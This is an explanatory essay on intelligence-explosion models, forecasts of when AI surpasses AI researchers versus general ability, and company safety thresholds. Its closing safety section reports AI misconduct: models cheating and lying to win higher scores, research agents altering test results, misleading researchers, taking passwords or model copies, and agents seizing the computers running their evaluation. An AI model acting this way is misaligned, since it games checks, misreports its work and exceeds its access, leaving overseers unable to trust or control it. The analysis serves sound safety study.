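Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even when r is 0.7 and growth is slowing, that takes only two and a half years, so a loop that eventually stops could still change AI a great deal first. The speed of the first doubling matters as well as r.

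The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but how sharply it does so also depends on β, so two forecasters could agree on r and still expect different speeds. Each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1 and β is 1/r. With r at 0.7, they find that each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. If β were 1, the figure would be 1.23.

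### Why growth would not become infinite

When r is 1.2, the times for successive doublings shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite number:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

If the first doubling took 30 days, the equation implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 232 days. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then. By the start of the 51st doubling, software would be about a quadrillion times as efficient as it was initially, and that doubling would take 42 minutes, which is too short for any company to design, train and test a new model.

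Eth and Davidson list physical limits on this growth. Signals take time to travel through a computer, and software can't improve faster than the hardware can implement the changes. A fixed set of chips can also run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. As software approached that limit, r would fall below 1 and growth would slow. The equation describes the steep part of an S-shaped curve, so the amount of rapid growth would depend on how far the first automated researchers were from the top.

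Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They combined r with three other guesses: how much automated researchers would speed up progress at first, how much they would get in each other's way, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Forethought's summary gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years' progress into that time.

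In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the paper, the researchers call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The least certain number is the distance to the limits. To estimate it, they interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then asked reviewers to check the answers. In a LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the real uncertainty was far wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

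It is also hard to estimate how much ability a large gain in efficiency would produce. The forum version gives Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what a million-fold improvement, or 20 doublings, might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each of these and the top human expert would also be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

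### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of software divided by that of labour. The table gives estimates for several fields. Most come from Epoch AI's researchers, as reported in comparisons by Eth and Davidson and in a later paper by the economist Karthik Tadepalli.

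| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Solving linear programming problems | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solving Boolean logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the estimates are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably been improving fast enough for growth to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. But estimates that count researchers miss changes in how good those researchers are. The image-recognition figure also measures how efficiently people could train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run each one.

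The historical data also come from a period when researchers were getting many more chips each year. If some of the improvement came from running more experiments, dividing it by the growth in labour alone overestimates r for a world with a fixed number of chips.

Tadepalli also objects that the usual equation treats more researchers and better researchers as interchangeable. This would mean that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much of that work it does per unit of compute.

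Growth would run away only if AI quickly became more efficient and also quickly learned new tasks. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that only people can do would hold research back. If AI learned new tasks but didn't become more efficient, a company would have to spread the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is learning new tasks. He assumed that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and calculated that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people now do 40% of the work, one doubling would leave them 16% and the next about 6%.

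For efficiency, he estimated that AI gets about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For learning new tasks, r is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is more likely to be the limit.

Both numbers were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. The figure also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Runaway growth occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

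In Tadepalli's model, growth can run away even though people always do some share of the research, however small. A company might therefore see runaway growth before AI working alone could beat its best human team. So superhuman design may be neither sufficient nor necessary for very rapid progress.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers, but not the compute for their experiments. If ideas only become useful after tests that use a lot of compute, adding more researchers won't help much. How much they help depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

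Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both matter equally, total research effort is:

(½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so research effort is also 1, and then AI increases L to 100 while K stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises to about 30. If σ is 0.5, it rises only to 1.98, and even infinite labour could not raise it above 2.

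Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from AI companies' spending, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per researcher, compute can probably replace labour fairly easily.

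Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes. In that case, growth keeps accelerating if r is above 1, as in the simple model.

Their second calculation counted experiments instead of raw compute. As the leading models get larger, tests at close to that scale get more expensive, so a company can have far more chips without being able to run more of these tests. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

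If σ is below 1, an r above 1 is no longer enough for runaway growth. That requires a negative β, which means each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused runaway growth without AI.

We can't tell from the data which calculation is right. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the wages. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs about 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

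The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson expect that with better algorithms, each experiment will need less computing power, so the same chips could run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that better algorithms also make the leading model more powerful, so a test close to that model's level still takes up the same share of the chips. Both can be right, because a company could run more tests if it stopped making its largest model more powerful, but not if it put every gain into a more powerful model.

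Better research taste could also get around the compute shortage. If researchers can learn what they need from a training run one-thousandth the size of the leading model's, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at predicting large results from small ones. But a superhuman designer might be better at this, and if its successors kept improving, the shortage would matter less and less.

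Eth and Davidson also discuss training time. If each generation takes three months to train, a company can't complete more than four a year, however quickly its AI produces ideas. More efficient training could shorten these runs, and AI could keep improving the tools around a model without retraining it.

In practice, companies will keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which companies earn more money from better AI and spend it on more compute. This could support faster growth even when software alone could not. But it depends on investors, power supplies and public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

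### Gains that appear only at large scale

A fixed supply of compute could also limit AI because some of the best past ideas may have worked so well only when companies kept training larger models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the older LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. But later improvements to the transformer, and a better procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, were about equally useful at every size.

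An earlier study suggests that few improvements depend on scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to the results of published systems and found little sign that new methods had changed how quickly performance improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' direct comparison of specific designs is better evidence about the transformer, but one large exception doesn't show that most improvements depend on scale.

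Cunningham and colleagues find the newer evidence convincing and use an extreme example to show why it matters. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (T). In the extreme version, capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. AI researchers could raise A to 1,000, but capability would stay at 100 until their company bought more compute. If T then rose to 20, capability would rise to 400.

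If this were roughly true, a superhuman designer with a fixed set of chips would soon run out of useful things to do. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train large models. An AI with limited compute would look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academics already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Good ideas can also be hard to recognise at small scale. Small experiments would have shown that the transformer was better than the LSTM, but they would have underestimated its advantage. An idea with no advantage at small scale would be much easier to miss. A designer would therefore need either good judgement about which ideas will improve with size or enough chips to test them on large models.

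### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked how much each point would have to raise the productivity of AI research for that to happen.

They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They also estimated that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive (1 / 0.065 ≈ 15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

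The best available evidence suggested a smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were probably exaggerating, and that the loop was "not currently strong enough" even if they weren't.

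On these figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56, below the threshold of 1, but it can still speed up research. If companies kept adding researchers and chips at the old rate, progress would settle at about 2.3 times its pace without AI, or 1 / (1 − 0.56). This is close to the doubling METR measured at Anthropic, though both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

The conclusion could easily change with different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If that estimate is right, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% they observed. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower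 and the threshold is higher.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to help research more than the last, so the gain per point from the latest models could be closer to the threshold than 9% is. At 15% a point, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October would take about 18 points. The unreleased model they were using is probably more than 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain per point would still be below the threshold.

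Ramez Naam objects that an intelligence explosion should be visible by now. The flat reliability he saw in OpenAI's agents is good evidence that no explosion was well under way in September, and Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. But METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken any broader claim that AI isn't speeding up research.

A slow start wouldn't rule out a later explosion either. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last. If the first took six months, the second would take a little over five, a difference that the available measurements could easily miss. The fifth would still take more than three months. By the time the acceleration was obvious from the trend alone, software could already be dozens of times as efficient as when the acceleration began.

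## Forecasts of the two milestones and the time between them

A forecast of when AI will overtake AI researchers can't be used to infer which milestone will come first unless the same people also forecast general ability. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave a median date of 2050 for general AI. These dates are about twenty years apart only because Clark expects much faster progress than the panel does, and neither predicted such a gap between the milestones.

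### The AI 2027 timetable

The AI Futures Project has forecast dates for both kinds of milestone. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would then stop growing. They estimated how long people would need to reach each later milestone from the one before it without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up that work.

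They placed two milestones after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). One is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over a SAR is twice a SAR's lead over the company's typical researcher. The other is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Median date | Years people alone would need to reach the next one | How much AI speeds up software progress |
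|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, unless it is already a SAR | 5 times |
| SAR | July 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
| ASI | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The 19 years come from a rule that each doubling of all the research ever done improves AI by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that automating a typical researcher at the company takes ten years of research and that reaching a SAR takes five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next jump is twice as large, so they multiplied the 15 years by 1.5 twice, which gives 33.75 years, or about 19 more. If the first jump had taken ten years instead of five, the rule would give 60 additional years.

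AI then compresses this time. The speed-up grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds, so Y years of human work take:

Y × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the step after a SAR, the time is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30 years. The 95 years shrink to 0.16 years, about two months. The median dates in the table are further apart than these times because the forecast also includes much slower outcomes.

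Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) isn't in the table, but it can't arrive after ASI, which is better than top experts at everything. Under this timetable, a TED-AI would therefore arrive at most about nine months after a SAR.

The most important estimate for the hypothesis is how much harder it is to be good at everything than to be good at AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this extra step takes about half as much improvement as going from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, because many research skills would transfer to other fields. By their rule, the step would take about 17 years of human work, or 25 days at 250 times human speed. They offer little evidence for the guess. If skills transferred less well, AI could stay ahead in research for much longer.

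The interval also depends on the speed-ups, which they based largely on small surveys. If each speed-up were a tenth as large, the two steps after a SAR would take about three years and 18 months respectively. Their own 80% range for ASI ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave a combined estimate of one year for the first step, rather than 0.3 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered the opposite order, in which AI automates ordinary work before AI research. They agreed that AI research needs broad abilities, but expected AI to automate it early because of the data and incentives. They noted that AI had already affected coding more than most jobs.

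### Earlier changes in the dates

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Newspapers often treated 2027 as the group's firm prediction, and the group has since added a note explaining the difference.

Those medians have shifted by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in 2018 Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was around 2070. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and has since moved later, to January 2035.

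The interval has changed less. In April 2025, Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030 and added a year to get his date for TED-AI. In January 2026, he expected AI to fully automate coding in mid-2032 and TED-AI to follow two and a half years later. A SAR would come between the two, so he expected a shorter gap between a SAR and TED-AI.

With Lifland's settings, the group's forecasting model put the automation of coding about 18 months earlier than he did and TED-AI about 18 months later. The resulting gap of five and a half years was about three years longer than in his own forecast. Lifland thought the model made the later stages too slow because it ignored AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he also gave unknown mistakes in the model as a reason to expect coding automation later than it predicted.

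Kokotajlo expects a shorter interval than Lifland does. The AI Futures Project says on its blog that they disagree about the period after a SAR mostly because they expect AI's research taste to improve at different rates.

### The November 2026 revision

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, which was earlier than his colleagues expected. He had also lowered his chance of a TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Both forecasts came before METR published its study of Anthropic.

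Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had raised Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its old pace. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
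| Continue the growth in the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

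For the last method, Lifland and colleagues started with thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works, and discarded those in which AI was not yet speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. In the typical remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, so it needed less further improvement. When they also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May, the forecast date moved later, because the remaining futures had slower growth.

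All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for a SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

These probabilities imply a short interval between the two milestones. If one author gives a 75% chance of a SAR and a 50% chance of a TED-AI by the end of 2027, then a TED-AI would also arrive by that date in about two thirds of the futures with a SAR, because a TED-AI would almost certainly be a SAR too.

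All six methods estimate when a SAR will arrive, and none measures how AI is progressing at law, accounting or management. The METR study moved both dates forward but gave the group little new evidence about the time between them.

Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less impressive. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase at both ends of that range, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.24 and 2.6 times the old one. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones thinks METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much".

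Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at slightly under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He expects a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) or superintelligence to follow quickly. Christiano also describes AI automating AI research first and then surpassing the best people at almost everything. All these forecasters expect the same order, but their dates differ by a year or two.

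Ramez Naam thinks progress will be much slower than such forecasts predict. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring leave out the messiest parts of real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents inside the company could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

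This criticism is strongest against forecasts based on METR's time horizons, such as the AI Futures Project's earlier ones. The November forecast relied more on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, while Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable figures, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. If Naam is right, a SAR is further away, but messy office work would also take longer to automate, so the two milestones could still arrive in the same order.

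### Why surveys seem to reverse the order

Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, seem to show the opposite order. The first survey, in 2016, drew responses from 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most of them estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which the survey defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Together, they gave it a 50% chance of happening within 45 years.

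A smaller group instead forecast when machines would be able to take over whole occupations: first truck driver, shop assistant, surgeon and AI researcher, and then every occupation. They expected AI researcher to be the last of the four, decades after the first group's date for machines doing every task. They expected machines to be able to take over all occupations in about 120 years.

The two sets of answers can't both be right if taken literally, because AI research consists of tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference, because respondents were told to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

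People may think about the two questions differently. Someone asked about tasks might picture a machine writing a proof or driving a lorry, while someone asked about an occupation might think of the work that connects its tasks, such as noticing that a project has gone wrong and deciding what to do instead. Narayanan's view is similar, although he expects people to keep this connecting work in most jobs.

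The forecasts for tasks and occupations were still 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. Researchers also gave very different answers depending on whether the question was about the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year its chance would reach a given level, so their answers are poor evidence about dates.

A comparison within the occupation group is more reliable, because the same people answered questions with the same wording. They expected AI to replace shop assistants and surgeons before AI researchers, which counts against the idea that AI research will be automated before ordinary work. But shop assistants and surgeons do physical work, so these answers don't show how the researchers would have ranked AI research against accounting or translation.

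The surveyed researchers may also have overrated the difficulty of their own job, because they knew its hardest parts but knew the other jobs only from the outside. They also answered years before language models could write useful code. The survey shows that AI researchers once expected their work to be hard to automate, but it's weak evidence that they were right.

### Forecasts that date only one milestone

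*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, used a demanding definition of general AI. The AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a date of 2047.

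The median date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century. Someone who held the median expert's views would give that an 80% chance, so they would see only half that, a 40% chance, of general AI by 2050. Their overall median would therefore be later than 2050.

The institute's definition explains some of the difference from the AI Futures Project. An AI that beat 90% of professionals in all but one occupation would fail the institute's test, whereas a TED-AI has to match top experts at only "virtually all" cognitive tasks. In other respects TED-AI is the higher standard, since it requires matching the very best people. The two groups therefore still disagree widely about speed. One sees roughly even odds of a TED-AI before 2028, and the other expects something comparable more than twenty years later. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, and the institute has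 said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second question has much stricter conditions, including that the system can assemble a model car. A delay in robotics could therefore push back the second date even if AI already surpassed people at every kind of desk work.

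In May, Clark estimated about a 30% chance that AI could build a successor unaided by 2027, rising to roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This doesn't require AI to be better at the job than people. An automated project would count even if it used ten times as much compute as a human team and produced a worse model.

None of these three sources gives a date for both milestones, so they can't support or contradict the order that the AI Futures Project expects. They differ from it, and from each other, on speed and definitions. Lambert comes closest to contradicting the order, predicting that AI could soon replace most remote workers but not the best AI researchers. That prediction is still compatible with a SAR arriving before a TED-AI, because it compares AI with typical workers, while a TED-AI has to match top experts.

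Surveys could test the order more directly by asking forecasters to assume that AI has reached one milestone and estimate how close it would be to the other. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. A follow-up survey could ask the same people what share of accountants, lawyers and other office workers AI could already replace. An answer of 20% would support the strong version of the hypothesis, while an answer of 90% would mean that the forecaster expected AI to be able to do most office work before it matched top AI researchers.

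## Why the order matters for risk and for safety rules

The order of the two milestones could affect how much warning people get before AI becomes far more capable, and how well they can control it. It also affects which safety rules would work. A rule that applies only once AI reaches human-level general ability would take effect late if AI had already spent months designing its own successors.

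### Late warnings

Most people judge AI by the products they use. If AI surpassed humans at designing AI systems while those products still made silly mistakes in ordinary office work, AI capabilities could start growing rapidly with few signs visible to the public.

Suppose a government plans to act when AI can do half of all office jobs. AI can now do 30% of them and gains 10 percentage points a year, so the government expects to have two years. If AI then takes over AI research and makes progress five times faster, it will reach half in about five months.

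This part of the argument depends on the order, and it holds only under the strong version of the hypothesis. An AI that could already replace typical office workers would not look limited, even if the best lawyers and doctors still outperformed it. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive before a TED-AI, but an AI that can replace typical office workers could still come before the SAR. In that case, people would have a very visible warning before AI overtook the best AI researchers.

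Even visible signs can be hard to interpret. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see the AI systems companies use in research as ordinary tools, with people still directing the work.

### AI systems that shape their successors

An AI designer chooses the tasks, data and scoring rules that shape the next model, so its mistakes can persist in later models. Suppose a designer that is very good at engineering but has poor judgement about people has to train its successor to give medical advice. It picks a grader that rewards confident answers, because models trained with it get higher scores. The successor learns to sound certain even when it should tell someone to see a doctor, and it may then choose a similar grader for the next model.

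Current models already show some of these faults. In his November lectures, Christiano argued that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. He says it can solve extremely hard problems yet misunderstand what the user wanted, and that it is good at pleasing an AI grader. He calls this a "nightmare combination" at a time when companies are automating AI research. This is one blogger's impression, though he reports that most user feedback was also negative.

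Only some of this danger depends on the order. A TED-AI would judge medical advice as well as top doctors, so it would be unlikely to choose the bad grader by accident. But it might choose one on purpose if its goals differed from its developers'. That risk exists in either order, because an AI can deceive people without being an expert in unrelated fields.

People would probably also understand each generation less. How much less depends mainly on how much of the design AI does and how quickly, and the order makes little difference. Suppose AI makes 2,000 changes to produce a new model, 40 of them harmful, and the company's checks catch 95% of the harmful ones, so two get through. If the company produces five generations a year instead of one, ten get through each year, and some of them may weaken the checks on later models.

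OpenAI describes this danger in its safety planning, which thezvi quotes. A model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, add security flaws to research software or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. These actions might look normal and do no immediate harm. OpenAI also considers that research agents might obtain passwords or copies of a model and run without permission.

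*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that research agents can reach a company's most sensitive code, data and models, much as a trusted employee can. An outsider who took control of an agent could use that access to subtly influence future systems.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. This risk would apply equally to an AI that reached human-level general ability before surpassing humans at designing its successors.

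### What AI researchers said about the risk

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common concerns were that a few people or companies would gain too much power, and that progress would speed up out of public view.

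The 25 were not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because of their work on related topics, and found ten participants through personal contacts or recommendations. People who worry about automated research were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews also used a broad definition, covering any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which takes far less ability than a SAR has. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies.

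Most participants expected AI to get better at coding and mathematics and then gradually take over AI development. One said a model that is really good at coding is already almost very good at AI research. These views fit the hypothesis, but they don't show when participants expected AI to become good at accounting or management.

The interviews are more informative about secrecy. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, 10 expected the models to stay internal, 4 expected a public release and 6 gave a more mixed answer.

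The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants also mentioned scarce compute. One guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would lose by selling that compute to customers. But ten mentioned that companies need revenue and investors, which gives them a strong reason to release what they have.

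If companies keep their best research models to themselves, the public will be warned late whichever milestone comes first, because a general AI that only its developer could use would be as hard for outsiders to detect as a narrow one.

### Reasons for less concern

A narrow designer could be easier to control than a general one. The program that designed NASNet could only choose the parts of an image classifier, so it had no way to deceive a reviewer or copy itself to another computer. If the first superhuman designer knew little about people, companies or computer security, it would have few ways to cause trouble outside its job. In that case, it would be safer for design skill to come before general ability.

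But today's research agents run on general models, and AI research requires some dangerous skills. The agents write software, use large amounts of compute and handle the company's models. An AI that is bad at drafting contracts could therefore still be very good at breaking into computers. In a single assessment, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity and rated it "High" for self-improvement. Christiano also discussed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

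Companies could use the interval between the two milestones to automate safety research. Much of this research consists of training models and running experiments, so an AI that was good at AI research should be good at many parts of it. Anthropic's agents have beaten two human researchers on one safety problem whose results could be clearly scored. If AI made safety research ten times faster, six months would produce as much work as humans do in five years.

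In those six months, the same AI could also do five years of work on making models more capable. Safety research would gain only if companies gave it a larger share of the AI's time or slowed their other work. It may also be harder to automate, because no program can fully check how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

Companies can shift effort to safety research when they want to. At OpenAI, the recorded time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September post of the same name. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and it sped up after the Hugging Face attack. But the increase was in human work, so it doesn't show that AI can do safety research well.

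It also looks better for design skill to come first if a long interval separates it from human-level general ability, because AI could then help companies with safety research before it matched top experts at nearly everything else. Companies would have no such period if both milestones arrived together. If the AI Futures Project is right, the interval might last only months.

Low returns would make the problem less urgent only if the loop also started slowly. With r at 0.7, ten doublings of software efficiency would take about 30 years if the first took a year, but two and a half years if it took 30 days. The slower pace would give regulators and safety researchers time to respond whichever milestone came first.

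Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their co-authors are similarly cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but consider the effect of this automation on AI's capabilities less clear.

### How company rules define the danger

Leading AI companies' safety policies commit them to extra precautions when a model reaches certain levels of ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a "Critical" model could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and a Critical model also requires them during development. OpenAI's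 *Path to Astra* (September 2026) still linked to this version of the policy.

The table paraphrases the levels that apply to AI research. OpenAI's are from the full policy it published in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's is the early warning threshold as Ajeya Cotra described it in November 2026.

| Company and level | What has to happen |
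|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have done in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated: either the model is a superhuman research scientist, or AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Anthropic | The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause |
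| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

None of these levels requires general ability, so an AI that was a brilliant researcher but couldn't keep a company's accounts could still reach all five. The rules therefore suit the order the hypothesis predicts better than a rule based on office jobs would. OpenAI's "superhuman research scientist" and Google DeepMind's automation level are also fairly close to a SAR.

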